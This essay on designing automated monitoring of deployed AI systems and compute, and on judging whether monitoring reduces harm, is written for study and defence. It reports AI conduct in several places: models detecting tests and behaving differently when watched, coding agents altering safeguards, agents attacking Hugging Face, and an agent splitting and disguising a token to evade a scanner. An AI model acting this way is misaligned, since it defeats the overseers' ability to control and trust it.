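# Does Automated Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems and Their Compute Reduce Harm? How to Design It and Judge Its Effect

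## What automated monitoring of AI systems and compute involves

Automated monitoring of artificial intelligence (AI) uses software to continuously examine what AI systems do once people are using them and what the computing hardware behind them is doing. The software, called a monitor, flags a small part of that activity for a person to review or for an automatic response such as a refusal. AI developers, cloud companies and governments have turned to monitoring partly because testing before release misses a good deal. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives several reasons for this. A model can respond differently to the same input, real use varies more than any test environment, and some models have detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion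 that they behave differently in ordinary use.

A monitor can flag most of the dangerous requests it examines without reducing harm, if nobody acts on the flags or if the people making the requests go elsewhere. The direct evidence on AI consists mostly of detection tests and incident reports. Evidence about whether monitoring reduces harm has to come from fields that have used it longer, such as road safety, pollution control, trucking and medicine.

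### What there is to watch

Training is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its internal numerical values, called weights, using large amounts of data. Inference is running a trained model to answer a request. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. An open-weight model has weights that its developer has published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it.

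Monitoring of users' exchanges examines what people send to a model and what it returns. This material is the easiest to examine because the company that hosts the model has it on its own servers, but the text often leaves the user's purpose unclear. A biology student and a would-be poisoner may ask the same question in the same words. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a tool called Clio that finds patterns across many conversations. Rao and colleagues quote its makers' acknowledgement that it cannot definitively determine what a user intended. Monitoring also reduces privacy, because the more detail an operator keeps, the more it learns about people who have done nothing wrong.

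For agents, the monitor examines actions such as running commands, changing files, making web requests and messaging other agents. Actions are often better evidence than text because someone can check their effects, but they are also harder to record. Logs of one task may be spread across many machines, and Rao and colleagues cite work on large systems of agents in which communication delays make it impossible to capture every agent's state at one moment. Some monitors also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Early results are promising, but researchers have not settled how best to build such monitors.

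Monitoring of computing hardware ("compute") can work without access to the content. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that cloud companies could probably use billing records and basic technical data, which they already hold, to tell whether a job is training or inference and how much computing it has consumed. This is called workload classification. Without access to the customer's code and data, the cloud company cannot verify what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. So compute monitoring might reveal that somebody is training a very large model, but not, by itself, that somebody is using a model to write fraudulent emails.

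One participant in NIST's workshops called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract." When a person runs one on their own machine, no hosting company monitors the exchange. If they rent the hardware, the cloud company may still be able to classify the workload.

### One event, from signal to response

Suppose a customer asks a hosted coding agent to test the security of a website the customer does not own, and the agent begins sending login attempts. The signal is the record of those attempts and the conversation that led to them. A classifier (a model trained to recognise attacks, or a general language model with written instructions for judging them) gives the signal an automated score, say 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the alarm threshold at 0.80, so the score triggers an alert. A human reviewer opens the alert, looks for any sign that the website's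 owner gave permission, and finds none. In response, the operator ends the session, suspends the account and perhaps warns the website's owner.

Monitoring can fail at any of these stages. The log may omit the login attempts, or the score may come out at 0.74, too low to trigger an alert. The alert may wait in a queue over the weekend. The reviewer may believe a forged letter of permission, and a suspended customer may open another account.

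Much of the uncertainty that Rao and colleagues recorded at NIST's workshops concerns the later stages. Participants said that monitoring needs thresholds that trigger a review or a correction, and that the plan for responding to an anomaly was often unclear. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" Human reviewers also may not keep up with the speed and complexity of what they review. Using another language model as a judge could help with this, but NIST describes how to balance automated and human judgement as an open question.

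In the website example, the agent had already sent its login attempts before anyone looked. A blocking check holds each attempt until it has been scored and lets it through only if the score is below a threshold. This can prevent the damage entirely, but the check must be fast, usually runs without a human, and can use only what has happened so far. Every false alarm also interrupts someone's legitimate work. Review afterwards can take longer and cover the whole session or compare several accounts, which can reveal a series of requests that each looked harmless when it arrived, but it can't undo the login attempts. An operator can run both, with a high threshold for blocking and a lower one for later review.

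### Counting what a monitor gets right and wrong

Four measures describe how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless cases. We can define them using invented counts for a monitor that has examined 100,000 exchanges.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

The **base rate** is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 100 in 100,000, or 0.1%. The **detection rate**, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of examined harmful cases that the monitor flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The **false-positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 999 in 99,900, or 1%. **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful. It is only 80 in 1,079, or about 7%, because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones.

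All four measures describe only the activity that the monitor examines. **Coverage** is the share of relevant activity that it examines. If the service handled 200,000 exchanges and the monitor examined half of them, coverage was 50%. If harm was equally common in the other half, the monitor flagged 80 of 200 harmful exchanges, so an operator who advertises an 80% detection rate would be catching 40% of the harm.

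A real operator would not have this table, because reviewers can count the harmful cases among those flagged, but the 20 missed cases are among nearly 99,000 exchanges that nobody has reviewed. Rao and colleagues report that the lack of reliably labelled data is a barrier to monitoring in general, as correct labels for live activity are often late, expensive or nonexistent.

### Four ways that monitoring could reduce harm

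A flag has no effect until a person, or software following a person's instructions, acts on it. There seem to be four ways such action could reduce harm, and they have rather different requirements.

The most direct way monitoring can reduce harm is to stop an act under way, for example by cutting off login attempts before one succeeds. The monitor must detect the act before the damage is done, the operator needs a control that actually halts it, and it must be hard to try again. When an agent sends hundreds of requests a minute, there is almost no time to wait for a human. The detection rate matters a great deal because every act the monitor misses goes through.

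An operator can also remove the actor's access, by suspending an account or, for compute, by refusing to rent out the hardware. This can work with a slower and weaker monitor, because a repeat offender only has to be caught once. It works best where a few actors cause much of the harm and the operator can tie accounts to real people. Much of the benefit is lost if the excluded actor can switch to a comparable alternative, such as an equally capable open-weight model.

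Monitoring can prevent attempts at misuse through deterrence, but only if would-be offenders know it exists, think it is likely to catch them, and have something to lose if it does. Someone with a free, anonymous account has little to lose. Rao and colleagues cite researchers who warn that an AI system aware of monitoring could change its behaviour and misrepresent itself, pursuing other goals where the risk of detection is low. This would look the same in the logs as successful deterrence, but harm would have fallen only if the behaviour could not move to unmonitored places.

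Monitoring can also help developers repair a model. Flagged cases may reveal, for example, that a model gives dangerous instructions whenever the request is written as a poem, and the developer can then retrain it. One clear example may be enough to reveal the fault, so a low detection rate matters less here than it does for a check meant to block harmful use. Most of the work comes after detection, when somebody has to trace the flag to its cause, fix the fault, get the fix to users and check that it keeps working. Much of NIST's case for monitoring is that it provides this feedback for design and testing. People who have already downloaded an open-weight model won't get the fix unless they choose to install it.

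Because of these differences, the number of alerts alone does not show whether a monitoring programme is working. A working blocking check may produce many alerts, while few alerts can mean either that deterrence has succeeded or that the monitor has stopped working.

To say that monitoring reduced harm is to compare what happened with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the monitoring. Three things commonly spoil the comparison:

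- Regression to the mean is the tendency of cases chosen for unusually high counts to show lower counts later, with no intervention, so that customers picked out after their worst month will probably look better the next month in any case.
- Displacement is the movement of harmful activity to another place, time, method or provider in response to monitoring.
- Gaming is a change that improves what the monitor records without a matching fall in harm.

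NIST's workshop participants raised a problem closely related to gaming, Goodhart's Law, which is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control.

### Who monitors now, and what the law requires

There is no census of AI monitoring. The nearest thing to an overview is the NIST report, published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, the largest with 157 attendees, and reviewed 87 papers. Rao and colleagues define monitoring much more broadly than the flagging of harmful activity, as any type of measurement of a system in use, and sort it into six categories:

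- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (how do people and the system interact?)
- security (is it open to attack or misuse?)
- compliance (does it follow the rules that apply to it?)
- large-scale impacts (what does it do to people's wellbeing?)

Automated monitoring for harm falls mainly under security and compliance, with some of it under functionality.

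The report mostly documents difficulties. Participants described a lack of trusted standards and little agreement on what to measure. Companies have weak incentives to disclose incidents. No single party can see all the ways a model is used. A developer that supplies its model to other businesses does not know how their customers use it unless those businesses monitor use and pass the information back, and an employer cannot monitor staff who take their questions to a personal account. On enforcement of terms of service, one participant said of the misuse of altered models, including to generate child sexual abuse material, "A lot of orgs are not monitoring for that." Such remarks are informed opinions from anonymous practitioners, recorded in notes, and do not show how common a practice is. The literature review covered only papers released by June 2025, so the report describes an earlier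 state of the field than its publication date suggests.

Cloud companies already keep usage records for billing and, as Heim and colleagues note, have legal obligations to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Under a proposed wider role, they would also verify what large AI customers are doing and cut off those that break the rules. Proponents acknowledge that some leading AI companies own their data centres and so would be monitoring themselves.

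In the United States, the NIST report surveys problems and creates no duties, though it cites a memorandum from the White House budget office that sets continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires "post-market monitoring" by providers of high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes software for filtering job applications, scoring creditworthiness and dispatching ambulances. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is the easiest way to follow the current text. Under Article 72, a provider must set up a documented system, in proportion to the risk, that actively collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's lifetime and lets the provider evaluate whether the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Article 3 defines the purpose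 of this monitoring as finding any need for immediate corrective or preventive action, which is close to the repair route. Article 72 does not require the monitoring to be automated or the provider to show that harm fell.

Article 73 also requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property. Providers generally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

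An amending EU regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules that classify AI systems as high-risk and the technical requirements for those systems. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts and medical devices. The regulation did not postpone Articles 72 and 73, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists them as in force from that day for AI in certain regulated products.

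It is still hard to see what the EU AI Act's monitoring rules require in practice. Under Article 72, providers must check that their systems comply with requirements that do not apply yet. Systems already on the market when the postponed rules take effect will generally come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. But providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Commission originally had to issue a binding template for the monitoring plan by February 2026. It now has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance that includes a voluntary template.

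## Choosing an outcome that shows whether harm fell

An activity measure counts what the monitoring programme does, such as raising alerts or banning accounts. A harm outcome measures the damage the operator wants to reduce, such as money stolen or people injured, and is ideally recorded by someone independent of the programme. Operators tend to publish activity measures, probably because they already have them. Harm usually happens outside the operator's systems, to people who may never learn that an AI system was involved.

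The usual activity measures can all change while harm stays the same. Alerts rise if the operator lowers the alarm threshold. Bans rise if the company hires more reviewers, and a banned user may come back under another name. A compliance rate, the share of checks at which people or models are following a rule, seems more closely tied to harm. But following the rule reduces harm only if breaking it was a cause of the harm and people don't replace the violation with something else dangerous.

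### What developers' threat reports count

AI developers' threat reports are the main public record of misuse that monitoring has caught. They are mostly case studies of people who misused a model until the company cut off their access.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include cyber attacks, fraud and biological misuse. Anthropic describes them as its most notable and novel cases and warns that they aren't typical, so they can't be used to estimate how common misuse is. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. A criminal group broke into a software company and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. These thefts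 happened before Anthropic banned the groups. The bans prevented only later thefts that the groups would have needed Claude to commit, and nobody knows how much they would have stolen.

Anthropic also tries to judge "uplift", meaning how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Uplift is an effect of the model, so to judge the monitor, we would need to know how much harm the same attackers would have caused with the model but no monitor.

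Published totals are rare. In a separate analysis of cyber misuse, Anthropic drew on 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026. The analysis does not give the number of accounts that the monitor examined or the number of cyber criminals among them, caught or not. Without the second number, 832 could be nearly all of the criminals or a small fraction. The figure also depends on how hard the company looked. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources as the ways it finds cases, so a new partner with good tips would raise the number of bans. Anthropic has since used the analysis to update its classifiers, so next year's total will come from a changed monitor.

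OpenAI counts operations and clusters of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) names seven operations, four of them covert influence campaigns. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, probably run from China, but doesn't give the number of accounts in either. It's also not obvious what counts as one operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how an inquiry into some AI-generated social media posts grew to include a fake research institute and its website. A less persistent investigator would have recorded a much smaller operation.

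Besides counting the influence campaigns it disrupts, OpenAI rates them on the Breakout Scale, which outside researchers developed to judge how far a campaign has spread. The two June clusters got the lowest rating, Category One, because they stayed on one platform and most of their posts got little or no engagement. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign in Latin America that ran a fake think tank with real, unwitting employees. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that this was the first Category Five campaign OpenAI had disrupted, and that it got that rating because politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result of it. A count of disrupted operations gives this campaign the same weight as one that almost nobody saw.

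The ratings come closer to a harm outcome than anything else in these reports, because the evidence is outside OpenAI's own system. For an earlier Russian campaign, OpenAI used follower counts, views and shares, and found that the main account on X had 172 followers and no post with more than four retweets. But audience size is an intermediate outcome, because people can see a false article without believing it. The operators' own claims are worse evidence. CNA reports that the Russian operators asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had played no part in but could take credit for. Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* explains that OpenAI also gave an Iranian campaign two ratings, Category Four for planting nearly 100 articles in real outlets and Category Two for its social media comments. An analyst who chose between those ratings after the fact could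 make the campaign look serious or trivial.

The latest edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from November, covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Google's Gemini models. The May edition drew partly on the work of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, which investigates break-ins for the organisations that suffered them. Its cases start with a victim, so they can include attacks that no AI developer's monitoring detected. But organisations that hire Mandiant are not a random sample of victims, so these cases don't give a rate either. Google also describes finding an attacker who planned to exploit a previously unknown software flaw on a wide scale, using code that Google believes AI helped to write. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the attack, and a single case can hardly support a stronger claim.

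These reports can establish that particular kinds of misuse happen, that the company caught some cases, and sometimes who was harmed. They may also help other companies recognise the same methods. They can't show whether misuse is rising or falling, or how much of it monitoring prevented. A developer also sees only the part of an operation that uses its own models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages.

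### When fewer incidents produce more records

The operator in the earlier example, with an 80% detection rate and 50% coverage, now extends coverage to 87.5%. The detection rate stays at 80%, so the share of all harmful incidents it records rises from 40% to 70%. Over the same period, the true number of incidents falls from 1,000 a year to 800.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
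| True incidents | 1,000 | 800 | down 20% |
| Share recorded | 40% | 70% | up 30 points |
| Recorded incidents | 400 | 560 | up 40% |

In this example, harm fell by a fifth, but the recorded number rose by two-fifths because the share recorded rose from 40% to 70%. The recorded number is the true number multiplied by the share recorded, so it changed by a factor of 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.4. It would have fallen only if the share recorded had stayed below 50%.

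The reverse case is more dangerous because it looks like success. A monitor may come to miss more incidents, perhaps because offenders have learned to word their requests differently. If the share of incidents it records drops from 70% to 40% while actual incidents rise from 800 to 1,000, recorded incidents fall from 560 to 400. The operator might well report a 29% reduction in harm when incidents had in fact risen by 25%.

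Someone who knew what share of incidents was recorded could divide the recorded number by that share to get the true number (560 / 0.7 = 800). But the operator has to estimate the share, and the estimate has to be accurate. If it knows only that the share after the change is between 55% and 85%, the true number could be anywhere from about 660 to 1,020, and the operator can't tell whether incidents fell.

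**Independent outcome data** avoid much of the problem. Banks record fraud losses, hospitals record poisonings, and companies report break-ins to insurers whether or not an AI monitor raised an alert. These records are incomplete too, but that matters less if the share of cases they miss stays the same. If one victim in ten goes to the police each year, a fall from 1,000 victims to 800 appears as a fall from 100 police reports to 80, which is the same 20% drop. However, monitoring can itself add cases to these records. Anthropic shares intelligence on its cases with authorities and industry partners, so some of those cases may appear in official figures because of the monitoring. An evaluator would need to identify and exclude them.

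**A fixed detection method** is the next best option. The operator can keep improving its live monitor while running an old, frozen version on the same share of activity for measurement. In the example, the frozen version would record 400 incidents and then 320, a fall of 20%. The operator could instead run the new monitor over the previous year's logs, if it still has them, and compare 700 with 560, but keeping people's conversations for a year reduces their privacy. A frozen monitor also becomes less accurate over time, because offenders who learn to evade it disappear from the count. It therefore works best over short periods, or alongside a random sample of activity that people label using unchanged instructions, without knowing which period each case comes from.

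**Severity weights** are needed when incidents differ a lot in how much damage they do, and the operator should fix them before it sees the results. Suppose the 1,000 incidents in the first year were 900 minor and 100 severe ones, and the 800 in the second were 650 minor and 150 severe. If a severe incident counts as three minor ones, the weighted total falls from 1,200 to 1,100. If it counts as ten, the total rises from 1,900 to 2,150. The totals are equal at a weight of five, and reasonable people could argue for a higher or lower one, so an operator that set the weight afterwards could choose whether harm appeared to rise or fall.

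### Truck drivers who complied and drove faster

All this assumes that the operator is counting the right kind of event. For example, the US mandate for electronic logging devices in trucks greatly improved compliance, but its effect on harm is uncertain.

US rules limit how many hours a trucker may drive before resting, because tired drivers crash. Drivers used to record their hours on paper and could easily falsify them. From December 2017, most interstate carriers had to install devices that automatically log driving time from engine data. In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year, according to a University of Arkansas summary.

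*Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) tested the prediction with federal data on millions of roadside inspections and all crashes serious enough to enter federal records, from January 2017 to September 2018. It compared the period before the mandate with about three months of light enforcement and with the months after strict enforcement began in April 2018. The mandate changed little for large carriers, which had mostly adopted the devices already, so they could serve as a comparison for small carriers and for owner-operators, who drive their own trucks.

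In MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers estimated that the worst hours-of-service violations fell by roughly 36% soon after the mandate took effect, and by more than 50% under strict enforcement. Crashes did not fall. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, gives the study's estimates as an 11.6% increase in crashes for owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks. Inspectors also recorded more unsafe driving, especially among smaller carriers that hadn't used the devices before. In FreightWaves' *Research reveals mixed ELD safety effects*, Scott attributed this to drivers trying to work faster because the mandate had cut their productivity. Many truckers are paid by the mile, so if a device stops them from driving unrecorded extra hours, they can recover some of the lost income by speeding, which the device was not meant to prevent.

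I would put more weight on the finding that crashes did not clearly fall than on the estimate of how much they rose. According to The Truckers Report, a trade website, crashes rose from 1,717 a week before the mandate to 1,912 under light enforcement, then fell to 1,703 under strict enforcement. Light enforcement ran from December to March, when roads are icy. The comparison with large carriers should remove much of the effect of the weather, provided that winter and the freight market affected small and large carriers alike. The reduction the department predicted is also about 2% of the annual total, based on 1,717 crashes a week and assuming it counted crashes in roughly the same way. Less than a year of data could easily miss an effect of that size.

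Later evidence has not settled the matter. FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the US government could not confirm whether the mandate had made roads safer. Trucking is an imperfect comparison for AI because truckers are licensed, identifiable people with jobs to lose, while much AI misuse comes from accounts that cost nothing to replace. But in both cases, the monitored behaviour is different from the harm. If a developer's monitor finds that 99% of a model's answers comply with policy, that figure measures compliance, as truckers' logged hours do. The developer still needs a measure of harm, comparable to a crash count.

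### Fewer seizures, more caesareans

The trucking study had to work around a mandate that took effect everywhere at once. Medicine has randomised trials of continuous monitoring, in which chance decides who gets it, so other differences between the groups should roughly even out. In labour, an electronic monitor can track the baby's heart rate and the mother's contractions continuously. In the older method, a midwife or doctor listens to the baby's heart at intervals. The monitor was meant to reveal a shortage of oxygen sooner, so that staff could deliver the baby before it suffered brain damage or died.

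*Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM) for fetal assessment during labour* (Alfirevic, Devane and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane review, one of a series that pools medical trials by published methods. It combined 13 trials with more than 37,000 women. Twelve of the trials compared continuous monitoring with intermittent listening. The risk ratios below divide the risk under continuous monitoring by the risk under intermittent listening, so a value below 1 means the risk was lower under continuous monitoring.

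| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31 to 0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84 to 3.63 |
| Death of the baby around birth | 0.86 | 0.59 to 1.23 |
| Caesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29 to 2.07 |

Continuous monitoring halved seizures in newborns, which can be a sign of brain injury. But the two trials that followed children for cerebral palsy found no reduction, and the difference in deaths could easily be chance. One plausible explanation is that much cerebral palsy begins before labour, too early for monitoring in the delivery room to prevent it, and that most of the seizures prevented would have left no lasting damage. If the researchers had measured only seizures, monitoring would have looked like a clear success.

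Preventing seizures is a real benefit because a seizure is bad in itself. But for predicting lasting disability, seizures were an intermediate outcome, a step that researchers expect to lie between the intervention and the harm they care about most. The same could happen with a monitor that halves the number of harmful answers a model gives, because the answers it stops might mainly be ones to curious people who would never have acted on them.

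The interval for deaths runs from a 41% reduction to a 23% increase. Such deaths are so rare that even 33,000 births were too few to show whether they rose or fell. An operator worried about a catastrophic but very rare kind of misuse will have the same difficulty, and will probably have to rely on intermediate outcomes and interpret them cautiously.

As a side effect, caesareans rose by 63%, and each one is major surgery that the woman might not have needed. The trials were mostly old and of mixed quality, and babies don't change their behaviour to evade a heart monitor, so we can't draw conclusions about AI from the figures themselves. But the researchers could weigh the benefit against the harm only because they had counted both.

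### Choosing outcomes for a scam monitor

Suppose a company that hosts a chatbot wants to monitor it for fraud. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes real cases from OpenAI's February report, including romance scams and fake legal services. The company's monitor would flag accounts that seem to be writing scam messages, and reviewers would suspend those they judge fraudulent. All the numbers in this example are invented.

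One company's monitor would barely change the total that people in the country lose to such scams. That total is still the obvious harm outcome, because it is independent of the monitor and is what everyone cares about. Suppose that people lose $200 million a year, $10 million of it in scams that use this chatbot. A monitor that halved the $10 million would cut the national total by 2.5%, and ordinary variation from year to year could completely hide a drop that small.

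A narrower primary outcome is the money lost by victims who received scam messages that match text the chatbot wrote. Banks and a fraud-reporting centre would ask victims for the messages. A team separate from the one that runs the monitor would search for them in the log of everything the chatbot wrote. The search must include unflagged conversations, because searching only flagged ones would bring back the recording problem. The team would set the rule for a match before the monitor starts, and would compare the results with matched losses from a period without the monitor. It would date each loss by the first message and wait six months before finalising a quarter's figures, because victims of romance scams often take a long time to realise what has happened.

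Counting dollars lost already gives more weight to severe cases, but one victim's $3 million loss could dominate a quarter's total. So the company decides in advance to count at most $100,000 per victim and to publish both the capped and uncapped totals.

| Role | Measure | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Capped losses of victims whose messages match the chatbot's text | Scammers reword the text, or fewer victims report |
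| Secondary outcome | Number of matched victims | Treats a loss of $50 like one of $50,000 |
| Secondary outcome | Share of scam conversations in a fixed random sample of use | Includes attempts that would have fooled nobody |
| Secondary outcome | Reported scam losses from all sources | Too broad to reveal a small effect |
| Side effect | Legitimate accounts suspended, estimated by rechecking a random sample of suspensions | Misses people who stop using the service out of caution |
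| Side effect | Private conversations that staff read | Says little about how sensitive they were |

The main weakness of the primary outcome is that it would also fall if scammers switched to another company's model. A fall can show less harm through this chatbot. To claim that fewer people lost money overall, the company would need evidence about where the scammers went, and the national total is too coarse a measure to provide that evidence alone.

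The company needs to set limits on the side effects as well as count them. A novelist writing about a con man, or someone using the chatbot to translate messages to a partner abroad, may look much like a romance scammer. Before starting, the company could decide to raise the alarm threshold if more than one suspension in 20 turns out to be wrong.

The company should keep counting alerts and suspensions because they help explain a result. If matched losses stay flat and the monitor has raised few alerts, the problem is probably in detection. If the monitor has suspended thousands of accounts and losses are still flat, the company may be suspending the wrong accounts, or the right ones too late.

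## Setting coverage, alarm thresholds and human review

A company monitoring its chatbot for scams has to decide which conversations the monitor examines, how much of each one it considers, how high a score triggers an alert, and how many alerts staff can read. These decisions constrain one another. For example, if the company extends coverage without hiring more reviewers, it probably has to raise the alarm threshold, and the monitor then misses more of the scams in the conversations it examines.

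### What to cover, and whether to sample

An operator can report nearly complete coverage and still leave a dangerous kind of activity unmonitored. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. These agents can access some company systems and sometimes try to alter their safeguards. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), less than 0.1% of this traffic was unmonitored in March 2026, mainly in custom or local set-ups.

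That figure of 99.9% applied only to internal coding. In August, after OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that monitoring had not covered all the training and other work in which models used tools. For models at least as capable as its Sol model, OpenAI now requires monitoring of all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that involve tools. A coverage percentage therefore means little until the operator says what it is a percentage of. Even a small uncovered share can include many sessions, since 0.1% of 20 million is 20,000. Those sessions are also unlikely to be typical, because anyone who wants to avoid the monitor will look for gaps in its coverage.

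Monitoring everything takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the inference it monitors, though this varies a lot between workloads. An operator that can't spare that much could examine a random sample. Sampling works well for measuring how common misuse is but poorly for stopping one-off acts, because a 5% sample leaves 95% of them unexamined.

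Random sampling works better against repeat offenders. Suppose a scammer has 50 harmful conversations with the chatbot, the operator examines a random 5% of all conversations, and the monitor flags 90% of the harmful ones it examines. Each of the scammer's conversations then has a 4.5% chance of being flagged, and the chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.955^50, or about 90%. However, if the scammer kept going until flagged, the first flag would come at about the 22nd conversation on average. The calculation also assumes that the monitor's misses are independent of one another. If the scammer's way of writing evades the monitor every time, none of the conversations will be flagged, however many there are.

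A common compromise is to run a check that uses little compute on everything and a more compute-intensive one on whatever looks suspicious. In OpenAI's August set-up, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They send possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more compute and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The operator should also send the investigators a small random sample of sessions that the first check did not flag, to get some idea of what it misses.

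### How much context to include

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that an agent spreads over several actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve itself. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it found an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The agent then split the token into two fragments, disguised them, and reassembled them when the program ran, so the scanner never found the complete token. The agent wrote in its comments and reasoning that it was getting around the scanner.

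OpenAI paused internal use of this model and built a monitor that examines everything the agent has done so far in a session. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the session if the alarm was false. To test it, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no detection rate. Because the test used known situations, it is weak evidence that the safeguards would catch new kinds of misbehaviour.

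More context can also prevent false alarms, for example by showing the monitor that a website's owner has authorized an attack on it. The main drawback is reduced privacy. OpenAI's coding monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's reasoning and tool outputs, and passes only suspicious conversations to human reviewers. Employees writing code at work can probably accept that more easily than members of the public who have told a chatbot about their health.

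### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a monitor examines all 10 million sessions on a service, 100 of which are harmful, with a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 of the harmful sessions and about 10,000 of the 9,999,900 harmless ones, so precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%. A reviewer has to open 112 alerts, on average, to find one harmful session.

Improving the detection rate would hardly help. Even if the monitor flagged all 100 harmful sessions, precision would rise only to about 1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 8%. When harm is this rare, precision depends almost entirely on how often the monitor flags harmless sessions.

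The operator can add a second automated stage that examines only the sessions the first one flagged. If the second stage has a detection rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, it flags 81 of the 90 harmful sessions and about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Precision rises to about 45%, but the second stage misses nine more harmful sessions.

This calculation assumes that the two stages make independent errors, so a harmless session that the first stage wrongly flags is no more likely than any other to be flagged by the second. That is optimistic, because the first stage will have flagged many of the 10,000 sessions for reasons that would also lead a second monitor to flag them. If 1,000 of them come from professionals testing security with permission, and the second stage flags half of those and 1% of the rest, it passes on 500 + 90 = 590 harmless sessions, nearly six times as many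 as if the errors were independent.

| | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Both stages, independent errors | 81 | about 100 | 45% |
| Both stages, correlated false alarms | 81 | about 590 | 12% |

When both stages have to flag a session, the second stage receives only the sessions that the first flagged. If the first stage flags 90 of 100 harmful sessions and the two stages tend to miss the same ones, the second may flag nearly all 90, but it can't recover the ten that the first missed.

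To catch those ten, an operator can run two monitors and raise an alert if either flags a session. If each detects 90% of harmful sessions and their errors are independent, together they would miss one harmful session in 100 (10% of 10%), compared with ten if they had identical blind spots. So the operator should choose a second monitor that tends to miss different sessions from the first, perhaps one that uses a different model, or network records instead of text. Two monitors with independent errors would also raise nearly twice as many false alarms as one.

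The operator can fairly easily find out how correlated the two stages' false alarms are by comparing the second stage's false-positive rate on harmless sessions in general with its rate on harmless sessions that the first stage flagged.

### When acting on an alert is worth it

Let p be the probability that a flagged session is harmful. Let B be the harm that the operator averts by acting on a harmful session, and C the cost of acting on a harmless one. Acting brings an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

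p × B > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (B + C).

B is the harm averted compared with doing nothing, and it can be much less than the harm the offender causes. If the money is already gone, or the scammer can open a new account in five minutes, B may be close to zero even when the crime is serious.

C is easy to underestimate because most of it falls on people outside the company. A wrongful ban can cut someone off from their work. When staff read a harmless conversation, the user loses some privacy even if the reviewer clears them a minute later. People who hear about such cases may stop using the service for legitimate purposes. A nurse, for example, may stop asking about overdoses. This last harm depends more on the monitor's reputation than on any one alert, so the operator has to estimate a total and divide it among the false alarms.

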